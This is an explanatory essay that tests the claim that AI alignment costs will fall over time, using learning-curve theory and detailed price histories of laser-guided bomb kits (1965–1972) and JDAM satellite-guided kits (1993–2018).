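# Do safety and reliability requirements get cheaper over time? Evidence from guided weapons and other technologies, and what it says about AI alignment

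## The claim that safety gets cheaper, and how to measure it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This takes researchers, computing power and time, and it can make the finished system worse at some tasks. Researchers call this burden the alignment tax, or safety tax. Its size matters commercially because a company that takes it on may lose customers to a rival that does not.

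One answer to that worry is that the tax will shrink. Judd Rosenblatt made this argument in a February 2025 essay, *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. He is chief executive of AE Studio, a software company whose commercial AI work pays for its alignment research, according to the careers site 80,000 Hours. Even where alignment adds cost at first, he wrote, "early investments will bring costs down". He compared alignment to precision guidance, which he said sustained military research took from "million-dollar prototypes to affordable components". Guided weapons, by his account, now outperform unguided ones by orders of magnitude.

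Rosenblatt gives no prices for early or late guidance systems, and no rate at which alignment should get cheaper. The sentence's footnote is a general remark about economies moving from zero-sum competition towards innovation. He also argues, with ten examples, that some alignment work improves the product enough to offset its cost, which people in the field call a negative alignment tax. That could be true even if costs never fell, so it needs its own evidence. The claim about falling costs is partly historical, and we can test it against old prices and production records if we are careful about which cost is falling.

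### What the alignment tax includes

Wiktionary traces the term "alignment tax" to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The online forum LessWrong defines the tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. This includes developer time, computing and lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, where nobody would have a reason to release an unaligned system, to a maximum where alignment would destroy all of the system's performance and be useless in practice. Christiano distinguished two responses to a tax between these extremes. Companies and governments can be willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it, which is the approach Rosenblatt is betting on.

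Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: lost performance, development expenses (staff, computing and payments to the people who rate a model's answers), and delay before release. He also suggested a way to convert lost performance into money. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, it uses twice as much computing, so the tax is 100%.

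Recent papers often define the tax more narrowly than this. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a safety-training method for reasoning models, counts only the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training, so a method could have no tax by this definition and still be expensive to develop. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts lost general capability plus the difficulty of fitting a technique into existing training. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found that studies of the tax measure different aspects of the trade-off, and it recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. That seems right, since a developer can always lower the tax by accepting less safety.

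### The learning curve

The standard description of a falling cost comes from aircraft manufacturing. Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, began studying how cost varied with quantity in 1922 and published his results in 1936. Wright held that the average labour cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled, as Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, recounts. Later writers named the pattern the learning curve, the experience curve or Wright's law. Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004), in *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*, write it as

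y = a·x^(−b)

Here x is the total number of units made so far, y is the cost of the latest unit, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the percentage saved per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). Engineers still use the formula. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, applies it to the magnets and lasers of power stations that nobody has yet built in quantity.

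A learning rate of 20%, the figure that *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) uses for Wright's aeroplanes, gives an exponent b of about 0.32. If the first unit of a product costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64, the eighth $51, the sixteenth $41 and the thirty-second, after five doublings, about $33. Five more doublings bring the cost down to about $11 but require another 992 units. A manufacturer selling thousands of units a year gets through those later doublings quickly, but one selling a few dozen in total never reaches them.

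Published learning rates are based on different definitions of cost. Wright used the average cost of all units built so far, while J. R. Crawford, who worked with aircraft data from the Second World War, used the cost of each individual unit. In the example above, the thirty-second unit costs $33 under Crawford's definition. Under Wright's, $33 is the average cost of all thirty-two units, and the thirty-second costs about $22.

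The measured fall in cost also depends on the starting point. Colasuonno reports a Boeing study that argued that thorough planning and tooling make the first unit cheaper and the cost curve flatter, because less remains to improve. A curve can therefore be steep because the first unit was expensive. Rosenblatt's comparison starts from a prototype, which probably makes the fall look larger than it would if measured from the first production unit.

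### Four measures of cost

People who say that safety has become cheaper may mean that any of four quantities has fallen: the price of the safety component, its share of the product's total cost, the cost of doing the same job as before, or the cost per result, such as a target hit or a tonne of pollution removed.

A hypothetical example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a law requires a soot filter on every new boiler. At first, the boiler costs $900 and the filter costs $100. The boiler gives off ten tonnes of soot over its life, and the filter catches half of it. Ten years later, the boiler costs $480. The law now requires filters to catch 90% of the soot, and a filter that does so costs $120. A filter built to the old standard would cost $60.

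| Measure | At first | Ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the filter | $100 | $120 | up 20% |
| Filter's share of the total cost | 10% | 20% | doubled |
| Cost for the same job (catching half the soot) | $100 | $60 | down 40% |
| Cost per tonne of soot caught | $20 | $13 | down by a third |

A boiler maker could say that the burden had doubled while a filter engineer claimed a 40% saving, and both would be correct. The filter could also get cheaper while each tonne it catches costs more. If the law had stayed the same and owners had switched to a cleaner fuel that gave off only four tonnes, a $60 filter would catch two of them at $30 a tonne.

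To see whether manufacturers have learned anything, we need to compare the cost of doing the same job over time. Wright therefore assumed that there were no major design changes during production. Rubin and colleagues estimated the cost of sulphur-removal equipment at different dates for one standardised power station, which always burned the same coal and removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide. A company worried about competitors will care more about overhead as a share of the product's cost, while a buyer choosing between a guided and an unguided weapon will care most about the cost per target hit. Rosenblatt's sentence mixes two of these measures, since "affordable components" refers to price and outperforming unguided weapons refers to results.

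Overhead as a share of total cost can rise even while the component gets cheaper, because the costs of different parts of a product fall at different rates as production grows. W. Z. Hirsch, in a 1952 study that Colasuonno summarises, found that doubling production cut assembly labour by about 25% and machining labour by only about 13%. If the two started at equal cost, five doublings would halve the cost of machining but raise its share of the total from half to two-thirds.

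Two measures of the B-17 bomber's cost, labour hours and price, fell by very different amounts. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* examines the records of the Boeing factory in Seattle that built it. The aeroplanes delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour per airframe, and those delivered in August 1944 took 15,316, a fall of 89%. The price the government paid fell by only 40%, from $242,200 for the first aircraft of the main production version to $144,824 for the last. Materials made up most of an aeroplane's cost, so savings in labour had a limited effect on the price. The last bombers also carried more armament than the first, so the price comparison understates the saving for an equivalent aircraft.

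The task of aligning AI changes as models become more capable. Leike noted that OpenAI had sped up its alignment training by reusing code and data, but he warned that at some point the same techniques will stop working on more capable models. The cost of aligning a model of a given ability could then keep falling while the cost of aligning the newest model rises.

### Why a curve does not show the cause

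Costs fall for many reasons. Workers and managers get quicker with practice, research produces better designs, larger factories spread fixed costs over more units, and materials get cheaper. Competition may force sellers to accept lower profits. Sometimes the customer relaxes the requirement, or quality falls, and the product does less. Any of these can produce the same downward line on a graph of cost against cumulative production.

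Rubin and colleagues point out that most studies record what users paid, not what producers spent, so a fall in profit margins can be mistaken for learning. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* explains that a learning curve with production as its only variable also attributes savings from research to production. This matters for Rosenblatt's argument because he attributes the falling cost of precision guidance to military research. A learning curve for guidance kits could show that they got cheaper as factories made more of them, but not that research was the reason.

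Economists had long used the Liberty ships, American cargo vessels of the Second World War, as a textbook case of learning through practice. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used newly found records of investment in the shipyards and of the ships' condition. Including the investment changed estimates of the learning rate, and the ships' records showed that some of the productivity gain had come through lower quality.

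Mishina could rule out several explanations for the fall in labour per B-17 because the factory's records were so full, which is true of few technologies. The timing counts against scale, since labour per aircraft kept falling for more than two years after early 1942, when Boeing already had most of its plant and workforce in place. Individual skill does not explain the fall either, because many of the experienced craftsmen enlisted or became supervisors, and the factory reached its best performance largely with women who had held a factory job for only a year or two. Mishina also found no sign that quality had dropped. The gains came with a faster flow of work. An airframe spent an average of 1.48 months in the plant in late 1942 and 0.48 months in 1944, and more interchangeable parts meant less rework.

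Statistics alone also often cannot separate the effect of production from the effect of time. If cumulative production doubles every two years and cost falls by 20% over the same period, "20% per doubling" and "about 11% per year" describe the data equally well. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) show in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the two models become indistinguishable whenever cumulative production grows at a steady rate, as it roughly does for many products. The difference matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to invest early. Buying more now brings the fall in cost forward if production drives it, but if cost falls with time because of advances elsewhere in the economy, a buyer could get the same saving just by waiting.

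Causation can also run the other way, since lower prices attract more buyers and so raise production. The economist William Nordhaus concluded in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that estimates of learning will generally be too high, because they include technical progress that would have happened anyway.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) made the best attempt to get round these problems in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, which again uses wartime production. They reasoned that the American military of the Second World War bought what the fighting required, largely regardless of price, and that output rose and then collapsed instead of growing steadily. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour in each vehicle continued to fall. Using 152 monthly labour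 records and cost data on more than 500 products, they attributed about half of the fall in cost to experience and half to a general trend over time. This is decent evidence that buying more of something can make it cheaper. But the effect varied greatly between products, and the data could not separate the effect of practice on the factory floor from that of research that grew alongside production.

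### Equipment cost and assurance cost

Assurance cost is the cost of showing that a requirement is met, through testing, inspection, certification or mathematical proof. It is separate from the cost of making a safe component. The US Army Air Forces accepted B-17s only after their own representatives at the plant had rigorously inspected them. Boeing's labour figures include only direct workers at Boeing and its subcontractors, so the well-known fall in labour hours does not cover those inspections.

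Equipment can get cheaper without assurance getting cheaper too. Suppose a $100 component needs $50 of testing before each sale. After five doublings at a 20% learning rate, the component costs $33, but if the test has not changed, the total has fallen only from $150 to $83, and testing now makes up 60% of it. Some requirements call for testing the design once instead of testing every unit. A $1 million test programme then adds $1,000 to each of a thousand units, or $10 to each of a hundred thousand. The cost per unit falls because the manufacturer spreads the same expense over more units, even though no one has become better at testing, and a new design requires paying for tests again.

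AI developers test each new model, so they are more like the manufacturer that certifies designs. How often the wider cost of alignment recurs is an open question. Leike considered two possibilities. Each new generation of AI might need its own fixed amount of alignment work. Or researchers might find a solution that works however capable systems become, and the cost of finding it would arise only once.

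## Laser-guided bombs, 1965 to 1972

The laser-guided bomb is a good candidate for the unnamed guided weapon that Rosenblatt says went from a million-dollar prototype to an affordable component. It began as a small research project and became a cheap kit that the US Air Force bought by the thousand. The kit attaches to an ordinary bomb. An aircrew points a laser at the target, and the kit steers the falling bomb towards the reflected light. Because the Air Force already had the bombs, the price of the kit is a fairly direct measure of what it paid to add guidance.

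Most of the early figures come from Peter deLeon's *The Laser-Guided Bomb* (1974), a history that the research organisation RAND prepared for the Air Force. DeLeon interviewed people who had worked on the project and checked their accounts against test documents where he could.

### The price of a kit

In November 1965 the Air Force ordered five guided test bombs from Autonetics, a division of North American Aviation, and nine from Texas Instruments. Texas Instruments won the competition and all the later orders.

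| Date | Purchase | Price per kit | In 1972 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1965 | Autonetics, 5 test bombs for $442,000 | $88,000 | $117,000 |
| November 1965 | Texas Instruments, 9 test bombs for $264,000 | $29,000 | $39,000 |
| May 1967 | Texas Instruments, 50 kits for $1.35 million | $27,000 | $34,000 |
| January 1968 | Texas Instruments, 293 kits for $4.7 million | $16,000 | $19,000 |
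| May 1972 | Texas Instruments, price reported in *Aviation Week* | $3,100 | $3,100 |

The last column adjusts for inflation using the consumer price index, which the Minneapolis Fed publishes for every year since 1913. The summary of deLeon's history dates the order for 50 kits to May 1968, but his detailed account dates it to 20 May 1967. The earlier date must be right, because the Air Force approved the larger production order in January 1968.

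At face value, the price fell by 89% between Texas Instruments' test bombs and 1972, or by 92% after inflation, but the 1965 contracts paid for design work as well as hardware. Texas Instruments first bid about $98,000, and the figure rose when the Air Force added wind-tunnel tests, flight recorders and structural analysis. Each contract also included three unguided test bombs. *Precision Guided Munitions* (Gillespie 2002), a doctoral history that draws on interviews with the engineers, gives the contract as $99,000 for a dozen prototypes and the price as about $10,000 each. The $99,000 looks like the original bid, so deLeon's figure is the better guide to what the Air Force spent, but Gillespie's unit price may be closer to the cost of building one kit by hand. The 1967 order also included design work, because Texas Instruments had to make the kit more rugged and easier to manufacture.

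The January 1968 production order is therefore a safer starting point. From there the price fell 81% in a little over four years, or 84% after adjusting for inflation.

Turning this into a learning rate is harder because Texas Instruments' total output by May 1972 is uncertain. If the company had made 10,000 kits by then, the inflation-adjusted price fell by roughly 30% each time total output doubled after the first production order. If it had made 50,000, the price fell by roughly 23% per doubling. Both rates are faster than the 20% for Wright's aeroplanes, though two prices are weak evidence of a steady rate.

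Rosenblatt is right that the price fell steeply, but in the money of the time it fell from tens of thousands of dollars, not a million. Adjusting for inflation brings the starting price somewhat closer to his figure. Consumer prices rose about tenfold between 1965 and 2025, when he was writing, so a Texas Instruments test bomb cost about $300,000 in 2025 dollars and an Autonetics one about $900,000. The 1972 kit cost about $24,000 in 2025 dollars. The Autonetics bomb came closest to a million-dollar prototype, but the Air Force rejected that design, and it never became an affordable component.

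### Why the price fell

The first large saving came from choosing a simpler design. Most of the Air Force and Army specialists involved thought Autonetics' refined steering system was more promising, and earlier military tests had suggested that a cruder one would not be accurate enough. Texas Instruments, short of time and money, proposed the cruder one anyway and reused parts from a missile it was already making. Its test bombs cost a third as much as Autonetics'. The Air Force decided to fund both designs and compare them in drop tests.

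The low price then helped Texas Instruments win. After four drops each, the two designs had performed about equally well, and Autonetics had the best single result, a miss of 24 feet. But Texas Instruments had more bombs left, and engineers used each drop to improve the next. Its fifth to eighth bombs missed by 27, 27, 12 and 10 feet. As deLeon points out, the company could show its better accuracy only in the extra drops that its lower price made possible. According to Gillespie, the Autonetics bomb would also have needed special wiring and a control box in every aircraft that carried it, and its price did not include them.

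The Air Force cut the price of a test bomb by two-thirds by choosing one design over another, before either company had made anything in quantity. A learning curve would not show any of this saving.

Repeated testing also exposed faults that would have been hard to spot in a drawing. On one Autonetics drop, the guidance unit came loose from the bomb. Texas Instruments found on its fourth drop that it had wired the steering backwards. A later series of more than 50 drops, begun in November 1967, revealed that the aircraft's canopy was reflecting part of the laser beam onto the ground, creating a second, fainter spot that could draw the bomb away from the target. DeLeon thought this problem could have been extremely difficult to isolate without extensive testing.

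The Air Force wrote its formal requirement late. The 1965 contracts required little more than laser guidance and an accuracy of 30 feet, meaning that half the bombs should land within 30 feet of the target. A detailed requirement followed in September 1967, nearly nine months after tests had shown what was possible, and called for 25 feet and guidance that worked at least 80% of the time. Even the urgent request for such a weapon from commanders in Southeast Asia was drafted by the development staff, who delivered it by hand to the commander in Vietnam. The engineers therefore never had to spend money trying to meet a specification that was beyond the technology.

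The Air Force postponed some of the assurance cost as well. It sent the bomb to Southeast Asia before completing the standard worldwide qualification tests and left reliability checks until later. Weldon Word, who led the Texas Instruments team, told Gillespie that the first generation was "riddled with problems", which the company corrected in the second. A military buyer in wartime may accept a product on these terms, but few safety regulators would, so this part of the saving may not carry over to safety requirements.

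The bombs became more accurate as the kit's price fell. In combat trials in 1968, half of the original 750-pound bombs landed within 75 feet of the target, compared with 20 feet for a redesigned version on a newer 2,000-pound bomb. The cost of doing the same job therefore probably fell by more than the price did. The price rose again when the job became harder. A third generation, which crews could release from low altitude, entered service in 1986 and cost three to four times as much as the second.

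Most of the proportional fall came during production. Texas Instruments replaced stainless-steel parts, left over from the missile design, with aluminium ones. DeLeon attributes the fall to changes like this and to mass production. After the 1968 trials the Air Force ordered another 1,000 kits, and by 1972 the company was making more than 2,000 a month. The kits also used transistors and early integrated circuits, which were improving quickly for reasons that had little to do with bombs. Neither history separates these causes, so we cannot tell how much of the fall came from Texas Instruments' own experience.

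The early history of laser-guided bombs also gives little support to Rosenblatt's emphasis on sustained military research. The Army paid for the first work on laser guidance, in contracts of $50,000 to $98,000 each, but cut the funding in 1965 because it had wanted the technology to use against tanks and the enemy in Vietnam was not deploying any. The idea survived because two Army engineers offered their results to the other services. The argument for sustained research is stronger over a longer period, since Gillespie traces several of the techniques to radio-controlled bombs of the Second World War, although he found no evidence that the Texas Instruments team had studied them.

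DeLeon attributed the project's success to six features, which he thought worked best together:

- competition between working prototypes;
- early and repeated testing of the hardware;
- requirements that took account of what the tests had shown;
- development in stages, with a decision to continue or stop at each one;
- decisions by the people who had the relevant information, often quite junior ones;
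- a contingency fund that could pay for the first prototypes without waiting for the normal budget.

These features explain how the Air Force got a working design quickly and cheaply. They explain less about the later price, because deLeon's account ends in 1968, when a kit still cost $16,000, and he mentions the fall to $3,100 only in a footnote. He also warned that "one should not generalize from such a small sample." The contingency fund paid for 304 projects, and only about a third reached full production, so anyone who looks for evidence of falling costs among famous weapons will mostly find the projects that succeeded.

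### The cost per target

A guided bomb can be worth buying even if the kit never gets cheaper, because it replaces so many unguided ones. Texas Instruments ran a computer simulation of attacks on 100 representative targets with 2,000-pound bombs. Destroying them all took close to 21,000 unguided bombs if pilots released them manually, 4,000 if a computer chose the moment of release, and 100 if the bombs were laser-guided.

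Suppose an unguided bomb cost $1,000, a round number for illustration. Each target would then cost $210,000 with manual release, $40,000 with computer release, and, with a laser-guided bomb, $17,000 at the 1968 kit price or $4,100 at the 1972 price. Compared with computer release, accuracy saves $23,000 per target at the 1968 price, and the later fall in the kit price saves another $13,000. The exact cost of a bomb matters little to whether the kit saved money. At the 1968 price, it did so compared with computer release if an unguided bomb cost more than about $410, and even the $29,000 test kit did so above about $750.

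In late 1967, before the price had fallen far, Air Force analysts reached a similar conclusion. They used the test results to compare guided and unguided bombs, and found that guided bombs destroyed more targets per dollar and needed the fewest flights for 23 of 25 types of target. Guidance was therefore closer to what alignment researchers call a negative tax than to a burden that shrank over time. Buyers wanted it because it made the bomb better at its main job, and their orders paid for the production that brought the price down.

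Both sets of figures came from organisations with an interest in the answer. Texas Instruments was selling the kits, and Air Force officials used the 1967 analysis to win approval for the purchase. DeLeon notes that unpublished RAND calculations supported the simulation, but only for hard targets such as bridges. A later Air Force study, quoted in *The Emergence of Smart Bombs* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010), found laser-guided bombs 100 to 200 times as effective as conventional ones against very hard targets, and 20 to 40 times as effective against soft targets and those spread over an area.

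One bomb per target was also optimistic in practice. Between February 1972 and February 1973 the Air Force dropped more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs and scored about 5,100 direct hits. That is roughly two bombs, or $6,400 in kits, per direct hit, although a near miss would have been enough for many targets. The Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam took about two dozen laser-guided bombs in a single raid in May 1972.

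Counting only bombs understates the cost of laser guidance because it leaves out the rest of the system. One aircraft often had to hold the laser on the target while another dropped the bomb. In 1972 the Air Force's laser-guided bombing was concentrated at a single base in Thailand, which had only 19 aircraft equipped to point the laser. Cloud could also block the laser. When this happened on a raid against the same bridge that April, crews had to use television-guided bombs, which damaged the road but did not bring down a span. Satellite guidance later solved the problem of cloud.

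Counting the aircraft would also make unguided bombing look worse, since dropping 40 or 210 bombs takes many more flights over defended targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 871 American sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge and 11 aircraft lost before the successful raid, while Gillespie gives 700 sorties and 29 aircraft lost. On either count, the aircraft and crews mattered far more than the price of a kit.

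Price still mattered to the Navy. Crews who had to abandon a mission normally dropped their bombs into the sea before landing on a carrier, and the Navy did not want to lose an expensive kit each time. According to *Texas Instruments Paveway I & Pave Storm*, an entry in an online directory of American missiles, the Navy used only a few hundred laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia and waited for the cheaper second generation before adopting them widely.

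## Satellite-guided bomb kits since 1993

In the 1991 Gulf War, bad weather and dust storms could stop American aircraft from using laser-guided bombs. The United States developed the Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, in response. Like the laser kit, it attaches to an ordinary bomb, but it steers towards coordinates instead of a spot of laser light. An inertial navigation system tracks the bomb's movements, and signals from GPS satellites, which are not included in the price of a kit, correct its course.

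JDAM's price records are far more complete than those of the early laser-guided bomb. JDAM's price fell steeply before the Air Force bought its first production kit and then hardly fell over the next twenty years and 300,000 kits.

### The price before production

Terry Little, a civilian manager in the Air Force, took over the programme in 1993 with a target of $40,000 a kit. Estimates based on past weapons ran as high as $68,000. General Merrill McPeak, the Air Force chief of staff, told Little that he did not want the kit if it cost one cent more than the target. This account comes from *Implementing Acquisition Reform* (Ingols and Brem, 1998), a case study written under contract to a Pentagon college and Boeing. Boeing had a reason to want a success story because it makes the kit, which it took on when it merged with the winning bidder, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997.

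Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The JDAM Revolution* (2006) gives a final unit cost of $18,000 but no price year. That figure is probably not adjusted for inflation, because the Air Force paid about $17,700 a kit in its first production order, in 1997.

| | As reported | In 1995 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate from past programmes | $68,000 (1991 dollars) | $76,000 |
| Air Force ceiling | $40,000 (1991 dollars) | $45,000 |
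| McDonnell Douglas's winning bid, 1995 | $14,000 (1993 dollars) | $15,000 |
| First production order, 1997 | $17,700 | $16,800 |

The last column adjusts the first three figures using consumer prices and the fourth using the Pentagon's index. The bid covered only the costs the contractor could control, which may be why the Air Force paid more.

The 1997 price was 78% below the highest estimate of $68,000, but that estimate was a forecast that may have been poor, and nobody built a kit at that price. A 1997 report on the Pentagon's procurement experiments, *Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM)*, gives a lower starting point. The Pentagon's independent cost analysts expected an average price of $48,600 before the programme changed its methods and $24,400 afterwards, both in 1995 dollars. The 1997 price was 65% below the $48,600 estimate.

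Little also recalled that Lockheed Martin, the losing finalist, had opened with a bid of $13,000 to $14,000, while McDonnell Douglas began at $24,000. If he remembered correctly, Lockheed Martin was offering to build the kit for about a fifth of the highest estimate before most of the reforms had taken effect, so part of the saving came from correcting an estimate that assumed the new weapon would be like the old ones.

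The evidence of a real saving is better for the guidance unit, which made up roughly 60% of the cost of McDonnell Douglas's kit. The 1997 report compares the unit's $11,000 price with $40,600 for its equivalent in the Joint Standoff Weapon, a Navy programme of the same period.

### How the companies cut the price

In April 1994 the Air Force chose two finalists and gave them 18 months to compete. It assigned some of its own staff to each company with instructions to help that company win, and it graded both designs three times. McDonnell Douglas tied its team's bonuses to the grades. The company had just lost a $1.5 billion missile contract, and its programme manager, Charlie Dillow, attributed the loss to price. Both final designs met the essential requirements, so the Air Force chose between them on price.

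Apart from cost, Little set only five essential requirements: half the bombs had to land within 13 metres of the target in bad weather, and the kit had to fit certain bombs, work with certain aircraft, survive use on carriers and accept a new target in flight. Engineers could give up anything else to save money.

The services also wanted a version accurate to 3 metres. According to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (1993), officials moved that goal into a separate improvement programme in November 1993, so the basic kit did not have to meet it. The goal later disappeared from the programme's approved requirements. The basic kit still achieved an accuracy of 4.2 metres in tests, partly because satellite signals and receivers had improved.

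Fewer fixed requirements and the Pentagon's retreat from military parts standards let the companies use cheaper components. The team responsible for McDonnell Douglas's onboard computer listed savings of about $1,900 a unit, including $1,600 from using industrial-grade electronics instead of fully military ones. McDonnell Douglas also saved money by letting the supplier of the GPS receiver choose the antenna. The supplier had complained that McDonnell Douglas's antenna design forced it to put extra components on its circuit board, and after the change it met its cost target. Suppliers provided 80% of the kit, so McDonnell Douglas could not have reached its price by improving its own factory alone.

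The Air Force also reduced its paperwork. RAND's *Cheaper, Faster, Better?* reports 50 waivers of procurement regulations and a cut in the statement of work from 137 pages to 2. It also cites some studies that found lighter reporting directly saves contractors only modest amounts. The larger benefit was probably that commercial suppliers became willing to take part. Most of the remaining reporting requirements came from officials responsible for testing and safety, and a few military standards were kept for safety and aircraft compatibility.

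The contract also changed the company's incentives. Oscar Soler, who succeeded Little, explained that a contractor paid its costs plus 10% earns less when it becomes more efficient. It earns $100 on a part that costs $1,000 to make, but only $90 if it learns to make the part for $900. JDAM's contract instead set prices for the first two production lots and committed the company to a schedule of prices for the next three. While the price stayed low, the company kept control of the design and had no government inspectors in its plant. If the price rose too far, the government could demand full cost data and make the company qualify a rival manufacturer.

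A low price can also come from lower quality, as some of the gains in Liberty shipbuilding did. To guard against this, JDAM's contract made the company pay for most repairs under a 20-year warranty, up from the 5 years first planned. The cheap design still had some faults, such as flimsy tail fins that engineers had to replace.

### Price targets in other programmes

JDAM became a model for the rest of the Pentagon, which from 1996 told programme managers to set ambitious cost targets and give up some performance to meet them. *Implementing Effective Affordability Constraints for Defense Acquisition Programs* (Kneece, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2014) examined twelve programmes that used this approach and judged only two fully successful in controlling cost growth. JDAM was one of the two, and it stood out from the other programmes for its simplicity.

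An earlier version of the policy did no better. Among programmes of the 1970s and 1980s, median production cost growth was 66% for the 34 with a recorded cost target and 22% for the 47 without one. The programmes with targets generally started later, and procurement changed in other ways over those years, so the comparison does not show that targets raised costs, but it also provides no evidence that targets lowered costs.

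Beating a cost target when the contract is signed is also a weak test. Aviation Week's *JASSM beats cost target by 40%* reported that Lockheed Martin bid about $275,000 for an air-launched cruise missile with a $400,000 target. Kneece and colleagues later listed the missile among programmes whose managers may have attempted "heroic" savings. They concluded that a cost target works only if the buyer can give up enough performance to meet it, which the buyer could not do in several of the programmes.

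That condition matters for safety requirements, which a manufacturer usually cannot trade away. JDAM's 13-metre accuracy requirement was also fixed, but the savings came from everything else. A price target may therefore still make a strict requirement cheaper to meet, provided that the rest of the product is flexible.

### Twenty years of production

The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM)* (2019), the programme's last, lists each year's orders and inflation-adjusted spending. Dividing the Air Force's spending on kits by the number it ordered gives a price per kit for each year. These prices exclude the laser sensors that the services later bought for some kits.

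| Year | Kits ordered by the Air Force | Price per kit (1995 dollars) | All US orders so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 937 | $16,800 | 937 |
| 2001 | 8,904 | $19,200 | 28,700 |
| 2004 | 20,476 | $16,700 | 126,200 |
| 2006 | 8,205 | $19,600 | 167,500 |
| 2011 | 14,551 | $17,800 | 212,800 |
| 2015 | 9,980 | $15,200 | 242,700 |
| 2017 | 28,941 | $14,600 | 308,200 |
| 2018 | 35,106 | $15,700 | 351,100 |

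The last column includes the Navy, because both services bought from the same production line.

Between 1997 and 2017 total orders grew by a factor of 308,200 ÷ 937, or about 329. That is 8.4 doublings, since 2 multiplied by itself 8.4 times is about 329. Over the same period the price fell to 87% of its starting level. The learning rate is therefore

1 − 0.87^(1/8.4) ≈ 1.7% per doubling

If the cost of a JDAM kit had fallen 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, the rate for Wright's aeroplanes and a slower one than the laser-guided kit's, it would have been about $2,600 by 2017. Including foreign sales and the 14,238 kits the Pentagon bought with emergency funds would slightly increase the number of doublings and so lower JDAM's rate further.

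The result depends heavily on the choice of years. From 1997 to 2006 the price rose by 17% while orders doubled more than seven times. From 2006 to 2017 it fell by 26% while orders less than doubled, a rate of 29% per doubling. An analyst with only the later figures could conclude that JDAM kits got cheaper faster than Wright's aeroplanes. The series as a whole does not support any constant rate.

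### Why the price hardly fell

One reason is that McDonnell Douglas had promised much of the saving in advance. Dillow chose to offer a level price "rather than bid a traditional learning curve approach". He expected to lose money on the first few lots and earn it back later.

The price of a kit can stay level while the cost of making it falls a lot. Suppose that the cost fell by 10% each time total production doubled, and that Boeing charged $15,000 per kit, the average cost of the first 40,000. The 500th kit would have cost about $24,800 to make and the 40,000th about $12,700, but the Air Force would have paid the same for both. The real prices do not show what Boeing spent, and the contract excused it from providing detailed cost data. Boeing may have learned to make the kits for much less and kept the savings as profit, particularly as it had no rival supplier.

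The level bid cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the price rose 15% between 1997 and 2001, when the original price commitments should still have applied.

The kit itself also changed, whereas learning-curve calculations treat every unit as identical. In *Complexity in an Unexpected Place*, Davis, Giles and Tate (2017) examined how Selected Acquisition Reports count what the Pentagon buys and found that design changes over time and mixtures of different products were nearly universal. The Army's Chinook helicopter programme, for example, counted four variants together, and new helicopters differed significantly from those built ten years earlier under the same name.

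Such changes distort a learning curve. New features add cost, which hides any saving on the parts that stayed the same. A major redesign can also make some of the workers' experience useless, so costs rise for a time. If the count mixes several products, it is also unclear how much practice on one helps with the others. ICEAA (2025), a professional association of cost analysts, published a method of correcting for design changes that splits each change into its parts and calculates how far each part sets back the curve. An analyst would need a breakdown of the kit's cost to use it, and annual totals do not provide one.

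JDAM has both problems. Its total combines kits for 500-, 1,000- and 2,000-pound bombs, and the 500-pound version entered production only in 2003. In March 2005 the Pentagon ordered production of kits protected against satellite-signal jamming. The price per kit rose from $16,700 in 2004 to $19,600 in 2006, but the Air Force's annual order fell by more than half over the same period, so we cannot tell how much of the increase paid for the anti-jamming equipment.

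The effect is clearer in 2018, when the order included 1,000 kits with a more advanced anti-jamming receiver. The Department of Defense added $68 million, in 1995 dollars, to its cost estimate for them. If the Air Force's 2018 spending included all of that, its average price without it would have been about $13,800 instead of $15,700. The Navy's price fell slightly that year, from $14,000 to $13,700, which supports this interpretation. Even at $13,800, the learning rate since 1997 would be only 2.2%.

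New features are unlikely to explain the rest of the gap. If the 1997 kit had followed a 20% curve, its equivalent would have cost $2,600 in 2017, so additions would have to account for $12,000 of the $14,600 price. Even with a 10% curve, they would account for more than half of it. Better accuracy and jamming protection had some value, so the cost of doing the same job fell by more than 13%, but probably by much less than it did for the laser-guided bomb.

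Annual order size is a further complication, because a small order spreads a factory's fixed costs over fewer kits. In its last annual update, the Department of Defense attributed $92 million of discounts, in 1995 dollars, to larger orders, or about 1% of the programme's total procurement cost. Individual contracts show little effect. The average contract price fell by 1% when the services raised their 2016 order from 15,000 kits to 22,644, and rose by 1% when they raised their 2017 order from 33,650 to 42,271. The 4,637 kits that the Air Force bought in 2012 cost no more per kit than the 14,551 it had bought the year before. Order size may have mattered more at the extremes. In its budget projections, the department put the price per kit at $15,600 for an order of 37,000 in 2020 and $20,800 for an order of 500 in 2024, in 1995 dollars.

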